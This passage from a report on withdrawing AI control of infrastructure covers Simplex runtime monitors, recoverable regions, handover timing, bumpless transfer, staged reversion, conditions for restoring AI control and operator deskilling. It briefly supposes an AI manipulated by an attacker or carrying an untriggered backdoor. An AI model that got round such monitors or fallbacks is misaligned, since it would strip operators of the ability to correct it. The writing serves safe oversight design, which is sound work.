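The panel accepted that a full or substantial manual backup wasn't justified on either safety or cost grounds, but it didn't think that 60 plans an hour was the only alternative. Its first recommendation asked NATS to review its contingency arrangements to keep as much airspace capacity as possible available without restrictions for as long as possible. NATS's own investigators recommended cheaper steps, which were to review the manual entry process and consider whether to train the Prestwick staff to enter full plans. The panel also wanted specialist engineers on site at busy times such as the summer, which would cost less than having them there all year.

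NATS added filters to catch similar flight plans straight after the failure, and installed corrected software on the night of September 18. It later created the post of Traffic Volume Manager and reviewed its use of different software in main and backup systems.

The contingency recommendation took much longer. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) still listed it as open in December because the regulator wanted more evidence from NATS. The Authority's *Addendum* (2026), published in June, records that the regulator is satisfied and has closed it. All 34 of the panel's recommendations are complete or part of continuing work.

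Neither update gives a new figure for how many plans staff can enter by hand. The regulator's chief executive, Rob Bishton, wrote in the December report that NATS's response to another incident, on July 30, 2025, had prevented a repeat of the 2023 disruption. This is encouraging evidence of how NATS manages incidents, but it doesn't measure manual capacity. Until NATS publishes a new figure, 60 plans an hour remains the safer assumption.

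The panel wanted stronger financial incentives for resilience, but the incentives have not changed yet. The regulator is considering stronger ones in its next review of NATS's charges, with a final decision due in 2028.

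## How can control be handed over safely, and later handed back?

An operator who deliberately withdraws an AI system can usually choose when to do it, unlike NATS when its flight-plan software stopped. The timing matters because a fallback controller can keep a system safe only if it takes over early enough. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly for machines that switch from one program to another in milliseconds. Much of their work also applies when the replacement is a team of people who need 15 minutes to take over.

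### The Simplex architecture

In the *Simplex* architecture, a capable but unproven controller runs the equipment while a monitor checks the equipment's state. If the state gets too close to danger, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade factory software safely. It describes a line manager who refused a better production process because the last change to the control code had stopped the plant, and the technician who wrote the code had since left. With Simplex, a factory could try new software while keeping a trusted program ready to take over. To demonstrate this, Sha and his colleagues used a computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. They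 invited the audience to put bugs in the control software, but changes to the software could only improve the rod's control, not make it worse.

The standby controller doesn't have to perform as well as the one it replaces. Sha and his colleagues compare it to an airliner's oxygen masks, which keep passengers alive without replacing the pressurised cabin. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. A fallback that had to match an AI system's performance might be just as complicated and hard to trust.

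Simplex is one form of *runtime assurance*, which means checking and limiting a controller while it works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and some newer robots. In this design, the AI can propose any action, but its proposals reach the equipment only while the monitor's conditions hold. The monitor can also reject a single action and leave the AI in charge, which is called *shielding*. For example, it might block a command that would overload a power line and accept the next one.

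A Simplex monitor reacts to the state of the equipment, but an operator may have to withdraw AI control for other reasons, such as a court order or an intruder on the server, while every measurement looks normal. Even then, the state of the equipment determines when the handover is safe.

### The recoverable region

Engineers call a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, but being in an admissible state isn't enough for a safe handover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

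The *recoverable region* leaves out states like this. Let *A* be the set of admissible states and *x* the state at the moment of handover. Let *φ*(*t*; *x*) be the state after a further time *t* with the fallback controller in charge. The recoverable region *R* is then

*R* = { *x* : *φ*(*t*; *x*) is in *A* for every *t* ≥ 0 }.

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller could take over now and the system would never break a limit afterwards. For the car, the stopping distance must be shorter than the distance to the wall. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles an hour, so it left the recoverable region long before it was two feet away.

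The region depends on both the equipment and the fallback controller. Better brakes or a quicker control-room team make it larger. An operator who halves the team after installing an AI system shrinks the region, even if the equipment stays the same. If the AI also runs the equipment closer to its limits, the system's usual state moves towards the edge of the shrinking region.

For a car, engineers can calculate the whole region with a formula. According to the tutorial, such methods don't generally scale to complex systems, and the region they find may be much smaller than the real one. Engineers can instead simulate what would happen if the fallback took over from the current state. A control room could run that simulation every few minutes, but the result would be only as accurate as the estimate of how fast staff work.

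### When the handover must start

Suppose the load on a power line is rising by 0.5 percentage points of its limit each minute, and staff need 15 minutes to correct it by hand. The load will rise by another 7.5 points while they work, so the handover must start by the time it reaches 92.5%. In general,

latest load at handover = 100% − (rate of rise × correction time).

If staff need 30 minutes, they must start by 85%.

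| Situation | Rise before correction | Handover must start by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a minute, 15-minute correction | 7.5 points | 92.5% |
| 0.5 points a minute, 30-minute correction | 15 points | 85% |
| 15-minute correction, plus 10 minutes to notice and decide | 12.5 points | 87.5% |
| Load rises by 0.8 points a minute, 15-minute correction | 12 points | 88% |

The calculation assumes that the load rises steadily and stops rising when the correction is complete. A sudden change needs extra margin. For example, if losing a neighbouring line could add 10 points at once, the figure in the first row falls to 82.5%.

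Designers of automatic controllers make a similar allowance. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long one time step lasts. That margin can be small when a machine takes over. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues tested Simplex on a simulated small grid where a neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels. To test the monitor, they substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched to the conventional controller about three time steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded its limit, whereas a team that needs 15 minutes to take over would need 100,000 times as much warning.

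That difference limits how hard an operator can run the equipment. If staff need 30 minutes and the line reaches 90% every evening, it spends part of that time outside the recoverable region. The operator can train staff to correct the load faster, or keep it lower. Otherwise, the shift supervisor should know that nobody can safely withdraw the AI during those hours.

It helps to give the AI a second, stricter limit. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses two boundaries, one for the main controller's normal operation and another that the system must not cross before the backup takes over. If the AI may load the line only to 85% and staff can recover it from 92.5%, the supervisor has 15 minutes to notice and decide when the load rises from the first limit to the second by 0.5 percentage points a minute.

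If an order to withdraw arrives when the line is already at 95%, staff have ten minutes to do work that takes 15. They might need a faster measure, such as disconnecting some customers. They could also leave the AI in control, with a person approving each command, until the load falls, but that makes sense only if nobody suspects the AI of causing the problem.

A monitor that checks only whether the next action is within limits can miss this kind of trap. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a learned controller in a grid simulator with a shield that simulated each proposed action and rejected any that would overload a line. In runs of up to 200 steps on a small grid, the controller lasted 164 steps on average without the shield and 188 with it. Random actions filtered for safety lasted only 102, so filtering didn't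 make a bad controller safe. A likely reason is that the shield looked only a short way ahead, so it could accept a series of steps that were each within limits but led to an unrecoverable state.

### How much can engineers prove about the AI itself?

An operator would need less protection if engineers could prove that the AI always behaves safely. *Verification* tools try to prove that a neural network meets a requirement for every input in a given range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* what the best tools could attempt this July. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. However, it classified images, and the tools had to determine whether changing its input pixels, sometimes just one, could change its classification.

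Other tests in the competition were closer to infrastructure. In one set, neural networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters predicted how to run a power system. The tools checked whether changes in demand could make those predictions break limits on line flows, voltages and generators by more than a set tolerance. Another set of tests covered control systems and required proofs over their entire range of states, but each system could be described with two to six numbers, while a regional grid has thousands of changing quantities.

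Even fairly small networks can take too long to verify. The competition's winning tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks on six image classifiers within 1,000 seconds each. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, although the winner did so only once.

Verification has made some progress on larger models. *Veriphi* (2026) describes tests on a 105.8-million-parameter model that plans cargo logistics for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. On four of ten sample problems, the tool verified that the plan still met its constraints when the inputs changed by up to 5%. It averaged 2.6 seconds per problem, which is fast enough to be useful, but four out of ten is a weak basis for letting a model act unchecked.

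It is more practical to verify a small component between the AI and the equipment. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) let a large model interpret a robot's surroundings and instructions, while a network with two layers of 32 units chose the final movement. They checked the small network against every message it could receive from the large one, so the result doesn't depend on the large model being right. Where they couldn't certify the small network, a shield replaced unsafe actions. The robots broke no safety rule in any of the three simulated settings.

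This works well for robots because a few distance readings are often enough to show whether a movement is safe. It would be harder on a power grid, where one command can change the load on many lines. Zheng and colleagues call full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote". For now, people planning a withdrawal should assume that nobody can prove the AI safe, and focus on the monitor and the fallback controller.

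### Keeping the fallback controller independent

A fallback controller is useful only if it keeps working when the AI fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex architecture keeps equipment safe only if the monitor and the safety controller run in every control cycle. If both depend on the same operating system, a crash of that system removes the protection.

Sha and his colleagues warned in 1995, long before the NATS failure, that identical copies give no defence against design errors. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in critical engineering, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that the main concern is a software fault in every identical copy making them all fail together. The established defence is to use different designs.

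Fallback software can differ from the AI system and still depend on the same inputs. If the AI cleans up sensor readings before sending them to the control-room screens, staff who take over will be working from data it has altered. The older optimisation program may also rely on the AI's demand forecast or use the same login server. An operator should list everything the fallback needs, including power, networks, sensors, forecasts and passwords, and then switch off the AI's servers in a test copy of the system to see what else stops. The test will probably reveal connections that the list missed.

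AI models can also weaken independence by helping write the software. If one model helped write both the main controller and the fallback, both could contain the same misunderstanding, even if the programs look quite different. Zheng and colleagues expect foundation models to draft monitoring rules, but they want engineers to check every rule against its original requirement before anyone relies on it.

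### Taking over without a jolt

Even a timely handover can cause trouble if the new controller immediately changes the settings. Suppose an AI system is holding a valve 62% open, but the standby controller calculates that it should be 40% open. If the standby takes over with that value, the valve abruptly closes to 40% and may send a pressure surge through the pipe. *Bumpless transfer* avoids this by matching the standby's output to the valve's current position before the standby takes over.

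Many industrial controllers calculate their output from the present error and a running total of past errors:

output = *K* × error + *I*,

where *K* is a fixed number and *I* is the contribution from past errors. While the controller is on standby, its running total no longer reflects what is happening to the valve. To correct this, engineers set

*I* = current valve setting − *K* × error.

If *K* × error is 5, then *I* becomes 57 and the controller starts at 62, where the AI left the valve. It can then move the valve gradually. The course notes *04.03 PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* describe a "tracking" input that keeps a standby controller matched to the equipment in this way. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* documents a similar function in a commercial controller. Many plants may therefore already have what they need.

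Returning to automatic control can leave the controller with the wrong target. On ISA Interchange, the blog of an automation engineers' society, Brian Hrankowsky writes that bumpless transfer in his plants usually means that the output stays the same when staff take over, and that the controller's target changes to match the current measurement when they switch back to automatic. So if staff have let the pressure fall from 6 bar to 5.5, the controller will hold it at 5.5 until somebody corrects the target.

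A standby controller's tracking input keeps it matched to the active controller, and people need something similar. Before planners take over from an AI scheduler, they should know its current settings, what it was about to change, and which limits are close. Altering the existing schedule is also easier than writing a new one while the service is running.

Another way to avoid a jolt is to mix the two controllers' outputs and gradually give more weight to the new one. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a weighted mixture partly to prevent sudden transitions. This could suit a planned replacement, but it leaves the AI with some influence during the change, so it is unsuitable when an operator suspects an attack.

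### What to do with the AI's last settings

Bumpless transfer preserves the AI's last settings, which is helpful if the AI was working properly but dangerous if it wasn't. Staff have to decide whether to hold those settings, return to a known good state, or move to a conservative schedule.

Good settings can become unsafe within hours as demand changes. For example, a pump might send 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour into a reservoir while a city draws out the same amount. At night the city uses only 400, so the reservoir gains 600 an hour. If it has room for another 1,800 cubic metres, it will overflow after three hours unless someone slows or stops the pump.

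Holding the AI's last settings is much worse if its last decisions are suspect. For example, an attacker might have made the AI raise the pressure to a level that old pipes can't withstand for long. Disconnecting the AI and holding that pressure would remove the attacker's access, but the pipes would still be damaged. Staff might also assume the pressure is normal because it didn't change when they took over.

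CISA's guidance recommends that operators maintain a *known good state*, which can help them decide when to restore equipment from a backup. For the pump, this could be a set of pressures and flow rates that engineers have checked. The set has to date from before the suspected fault or intrusion and suit present conditions. Settings from three in the morning won't work at six in the evening, so the operator needs different sets for different times of day and seasons.

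A conservative schedule is a plan that has larger safety margins and that staff or simple software can prepare without the AI. The water company might keep the pressure low and the reservoir between half and four-fifths full. This would use more electricity or supply less water, but staff could act without first finding out which of the AI's decisions were bad.

| Choice | When it is suitable | Main danger |
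|---|---|---|
| Hold the last settings | The AI's judgement is not in doubt and conditions are steady | Settings go out of date, or preserve a bad decision |
| Return to a known good state | Staff have a checked record that fits current conditions | The record may postdate the intrusion, or suit a different demand |
| Move to a conservative schedule | Staff doubt the AI's recent decisions | Lower throughput or higher costs |

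If the supplier has gone bankrupt, staff can reasonably keep the AI's settings while they prepare a new plan. If they suspect the AI's judgement, they should usually switch to a conservative schedule. They should start with the settings that could cause serious harm soonest, such as pipe pressure, and leave a slightly inefficient pump until later. Most changes should be gradual, but staff should make a sudden change if a pipe might otherwise burst.

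### By function, by area or all at once?

Staged reversion gives staff less to take over at a time. They might withdraw the AI's authority over pumps before its authority over maintenance, or take over one district before the next. If one specialist team needs 40 minutes for each of six areas, though, the whole withdrawal takes four hours. Six teams working at once could finish in 40 minutes, but the operator may not have that many.

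While control is split between the AI and the staff, they may work against each other. Suppose staff control the northern half of a grid while the AI still controls the southern half. Supply falls 100 megawatts short, so the staff add 100 megawatts and the AI does the same. Either response alone would have been correct, but together they leave the grid with 100 megawatts too much. If both then cut 100 megawatts, the grid is short again.

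To prevent this, the operator should make one controller responsible for each shared quantity. In the example, the staff could correct any shortfall while the AI kept the flow between the two halves at an agreed level. If the AI can't follow such an instruction reliably, the operator shouldn't divide the grid this way.

Withdrawing by function can produce a different conflict. If planners take over the generation schedule while the AI continues to schedule maintenance, the AI could take a line out of service that the planners' evening schedule needs. Functions that depend on each other's outputs should therefore be withdrawn together. CISA advises operators to keep an inventory of AI components and of other components that rely on them, which would be a good place to look for these dependencies.

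| Method | Advantage | Main danger | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| By function | Staff learn one task at a time | Remaining AI functions may undermine the staff's plan | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| By area | A small team can move from place to place | Controllers may conflict at the boundaries | Planned replacement |
| All at once | No mixed control | Needs the most staff, and a mistake affects everything | Suspected attack |

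Sha and his colleagues designed a two-phase method for replacing several software components together. In the first phase, the new components run on live data, without controlling anything, until they are all steady. The system then switches all the new components on and all the old ones off at the same moment. If any switch fails, the system can go back to the old components.

An operator could use the first phase to get every team ready before any of them takes over. Reversing the handover is harder, because it means restoring the AI that the operator has just decided to remove. Restoring it for an hour may be acceptable if it was removed because of an expired licence. If it was removed because of an attack, staff need another fallback when one team can't take over, such as a stricter demand restriction or a safe stop for that area.

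### What must be true before the AI returns?

The operator should understand the cause before restoring AI control. Restarting the system isn't enough, as NATS found with its flight-plan program. With an AI system, the cause might be bad data, a poorly specified goal or a security breach, and each needs a different remedy. Staff should also be able to reproduce the problem in a test system and show that the corrected version doesn't have it.

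The backlog should also be manageable before the AI resumes control. A large backlog occupies staff who should be supervising the return, and the AI may have had little training on backlogs that size. A warehouse model trained on days with 200 waiting orders might do badly with 3,000. The operator could sensibly require that the backlog is shrinking and that staff could clear the rest within a shift without the AI's help. It could relax this requirement if the AI was withdrawn for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

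The AI should then run in parallel without authority. It receives live data and produces decisions, but staff keep control and compare the results. The connection needs to be one-way, so that the AI can receive data but can't send commands. Sha and his colleagues included parallel running in their method for replacing a single component. CISA's guidance recommends testing away from the live service first, including tests with real hardware connected.

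The right length for the parallel run depends on the error rate the operator wants to rule out. If an AI system makes *n* independent decisions without a serious error, engineers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 such decisions, that limit is 1%. At one decision every five minutes, lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 decisions, or about ten days. Lowering it to 0.001% would take nearly three years, which is why Corsi and colleagues consider testing alone infeasible for systems that need this level of safety.

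Those figures are optimistic because decisions made five minutes apart are rarely independent, and ten days in May include no winter storms. A parallel run also can't reveal a backdoor that nobody triggers, and it doesn't fully test how the equipment responds to the AI, because staff are still giving the commands. When the AI and the staff disagree, the operator should check later which choice would have worked better, since staff who are new to the job will sometimes be wrong.

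The operator can then restore authority in steps. The AI might start by giving advice, then act only with approval, and later act alone within narrow limits before it gets its full authority back. The operator can also restore AI control in one area before the others, as Washington's Metro did when it restored automatic driving to one line first. Each step should have a minimum length and a written condition for going back, so staff don't have to argue about either during a busy shift.

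The threshold for returning control to the AI should be stricter than the one for taking it away. If the supervisor withdraws the AI when a line reaches 92.5% and restores it as soon as the load falls below that, a load moving between 92% and 93% could cause a handover every few minutes. Damare and colleagues avoided this by switching back only when the system was likely to stay clear of the threshold for several time steps. Staff might wait until the line had stayed below 85% for an hour.

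Damare's rule depends only on the grid's condition, not on whether the neural network is still faulty. That is reasonable when an automatic monitor can switch control back within milliseconds. A team that needs 15 minutes to do the same has much less protection against a second failure, so it should repair the AI before considering the state of the line.

### When the AI should stay out

Sometimes the operator should not restore AI control at all, most clearly when investigators can't find the cause of the fault or the supplier won't provide the records they need. A month without further trouble is weak evidence that the fault is gone if it originally took two years to appear.

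An unexplained fault might be tolerable in an AI system that only gives advice. The rule for deciding on withdrawal, which compares expected harm with cost, also applies to handing control back. Suppose full AI control saves £3m a year but carries a 1% annual chance of a £500m accident. The expected harm is £5m a year, so operators should not restore full control. If staff approve every command, the savings might fall to £2m and the chance of an accident to 0.2%. The expected harm is then £1m a year, so a limited return is worthwhile.

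The fallback may also work better than expected. After six months, a utility might find that its older optimisation program costs only slightly more to run than the AI did. Managers may still want to restore the AI because they have paid for it, but restoring it won't recover that money.

An AI system also shouldn't return if the operator couldn't withdraw it again. That could happen if the operator has sent the temporary staff home, let the older program's licence lapse, or promised customers the extra capacity before the AI has shown it can provide it. The second withdrawal would then be harder than the first. The operator should therefore keep the fallback ready throughout the return and afterwards.

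## Do people keep the skills to take over?

An operator can keep an old scheduling program ready by renewing its licence and feeding it current data. Keeping people ready is harder because they lose skills they don't practise, and an AI system that works well gives them few chances to practise. Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots, who use conventional automation, and from doctors who use AI to examine patients. Much less comes from control rooms.

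### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. Their designers tended to see people as unreliable and automated as much as they could. The operator was left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and with watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

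Operators need practice to take over, and automation removes that practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting in a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots the target in both directions. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was wrong. Something is usually wrong when a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

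Operators also get worse at diagnosing faults. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process works by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Human monitoring isn't a reliable safeguard either. After about half an hour, even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where little happens. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they are made. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their staff rarely have to intervene.

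This argument draws on earlier research and plant experience, not an experiment. But a later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

Bainbridge's argument implies three problems for anyone planning to withdraw an AI system. Staff may have lost skill, they may not know the current state of the infrastructure, and too few people may ever have learned the work. More training helps with lost skill, but even a fully trained dispatcher who has just taken over doesn't know which power lines are close to their limits.

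### What airline pilots forget

In a 1998 Australian survey described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43% of pilots said their manual flying had declined after they moved to more automated aircraft, though a survey can't show whether they were right. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator with and without different parts of the automation.

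The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. They could still read the instruments and hold a course, even though few of them practised without computer guidance. They did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves or work out which instrument was wrong.

| Task | Pilots who made a serious error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon without the flight computer | 1 |
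| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |
| Hold altitude when their own altimeter was faulty | 12 |
| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 |

Only one pilot navigated the whole arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a serious error. In the altimeter test, all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

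The experiment has no baseline measurement and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show that automation caused these errors. Casner and colleagues also chose an unfamiliar airport, switched off some of the warnings, and told the copilot not to point out mistakes, so real crews would probably do better. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, picture their position and recognise abnormal situations.

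Hand-flying skills do fade somewhat. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they appear to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude, while the larger test scored how far pilots deviated from the approach path.

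For infrastructure, the loss of thinking skills matters more than the loss of manual skills, because few dispatchers need fine manual control but all of them need to know what comes next and notice when a reading can't be right.

When abandoning a landing, pilots flying by hand missed 12 of 32 speed targets with some automation still on, but only 2 of 32 with all of it off. An operator who plans to return to manual control in stages should therefore have staff practise the intermediate stages as well as fully manual work.

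### How quickly does skill fade?

The best general estimate comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 457 reports on people who learned a physical procedure and then stopped using it. They lost half of what they had gained in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of what they had gained in speed after about 13. If the loss is steady, it looks like this:

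| Months without practice | Gain in accuracy lost | Gain in speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | 23% | 12% |
| 6 | 46% | 23% |
| 12 | 92% | 46% |

Accuracy fades about twice as fast as speed, so staff who return to a job after six months may work fast enough to seem competent while making many more mistakes. A test that only counts how many orders or flight plans they process per hour would not detect those mistakes.

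These averages cover very different tasks, so they are only a rough guide for a control room. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), included only tasks with a physical component, so it largely leaves out scheduling and diagnosis. Someone who has done a job for 20 years will probably forget more slowly than someone who has just finished a course. People who have only taken a course can lose a great deal of skill. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

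### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% in the three months after.

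Lack of practice can hardly explain this, because after the software arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made doctors less focused and less motivated when it was off. If that is right, an operator could schedule plenty of manual shifts and still see worse manual work.

However, something other than AI may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the doctors had AI. A change in workload or patient mix could have lowered both figures. The fall without AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. In a published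 reply to letters, they call the study hypothesis-generating.

Two other studies found no decline.

| Study | Doctors | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norwegian trial | 6 experienced | 28.3% before AI, 27.2% after its removal |
| Norwegian trial | 7 less experienced | 31.9% before AI, 36.3% after its removal |
| Japanese study | 53 | No decline over three years |

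*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian trial, in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. Neither change in the table is statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a detection rate as low as about 23%, which would be a fall almost as large as the Polish one.

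Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI with other patients, and that the effect wears off after AI is removed. If so, staff would recover with time after a withdrawal. The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doesn't fit this explanation well. Half the hospital's examination units had AI throughout, yet detection in the other half did not fall. However, the study covered a single hospital without random assignment, and three years of extra experience could have hidden a small loss.

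*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, where doctors suffered a loss of about a fifth. Neither that result nor the reassuring ones are strong enough to plan on, so it is reasonable for an operator to treat a similar loss as possible and test its own staff for it.

### What is known about control rooms

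Power grid operators may not have used AI long enough to show much skill loss. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the choice to them.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, split into four groups with different levels of support. One group had an AI adviser. Comparing the groups can show whether the adviser helps people respond to alarms. But the participants were mostly young chemical engineers who hadn't spent years relying on AI, so the experiment can't show how staff who had would cope without it.

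Unlike Casner and colleagues, an operator about to install AI can measure how well staff do the job now and repeat the same test every year.

### Knowing the state of the system

Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has to get that feel while already in charge, and until they do, they can make decisions only on minimal information.

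The handover calculation has to include the time staff need to understand the situation. In the earlier power-line example, staff who needed 15 minutes to correct a rising load had to start by the time it reached 92.5% of the line's limit. If they first need 20 minutes for that understanding, they must start by the time the load reaches 82.5%.

Automation can also hide problems that staff will have to handle when they take over. Suppose a water main starts to leak and an AI controller keeps the pressure steady by running the pumps harder. The pressure reading stays normal until the pumps reach full power, and then it drops sharply. Staff would have had hours of warning if their screens had also shown how hard the pumps were working.

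People's attention drifts more when automation is in charge. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This correlation comes from 16 pilots, and weaker pilots may simply daydream more, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's view of monitoring.

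When a withdrawal is planned, the incoming team can get up to date simply by following the system for half an hour before taking control. A sudden withdrawal allows no overlap, so at least one person on each shift should keep track of the system's current state as part of their normal work.

### Too few people who ever learned

Control rooms also lose manual skills when experienced staff leave. If 8% of a control room's staff leave each year and their replacements learn only to work with the AI, 66% of the staff will have done the job by hand after five years, 43% after ten and 29% after fifteen. The evidence that manual skills last does not cover these replacements, since Casner and colleagues stress that it applies only to people who mastered those skills in the first place.

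Experienced staff may not have time to pass on what they know. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, write that expert grid operators have growing workloads and limited capacity to mentor newcomers. They propose an AI assistant that would help trainees explore how a grid behaves in simulation. This could be useful, but if the assistant runs on the same model that controls the grid, an operator who stops trusting the model also loses the training assistant.

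Learning with AI isn't necessarily bad for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. Software that points out growths may also teach trainees what growths look like, whereas a scheduling program that produces a finished timetable gives them much less to learn from.

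### Which kinds of practice help?

Regular manual operation is the most obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impractical. Some staff may want the practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control.

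The cost of practice can be modest. Suppose a control room has five teams and runs three shifts a day, or 1,095 a year. If each team works one shift without AI every two months, the control room runs 30 manual shifts a year, less than 3% of the total. If each manual shift uses an extra £10,000 in fuel, the practice costs £300,000 a year. At the fading rates above, staff would lose about 15% of their gain in accuracy over two months without practice, although thinking skills may need more frequent practice than that.

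What staff do in those shifts matters more than the number of hours. Of the 16 pilots in the simulator study, 11 sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two also switched off the computer guidance that told them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues think following such guidance by hand probably isn't enough practice. A dispatcher who types in an AI's schedule is doing much the same thing, so the shift is useful practice only if the dispatcher writes the schedule.

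Managers will prefer to hold manual shifts on quiet days, when a mistake would do little harm, so staff will practise the easy cases and meet the hard ones for the first time in an emergency. Simulators can let them practise the hard cases too. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only training for fast, precise reactions needed an expensive replica. But nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of a fixed response to each fault.

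The pilots' results support her argument. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the three instrument failures than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures. A control-room trainer should therefore change the fault each time and not announce it beforehand.

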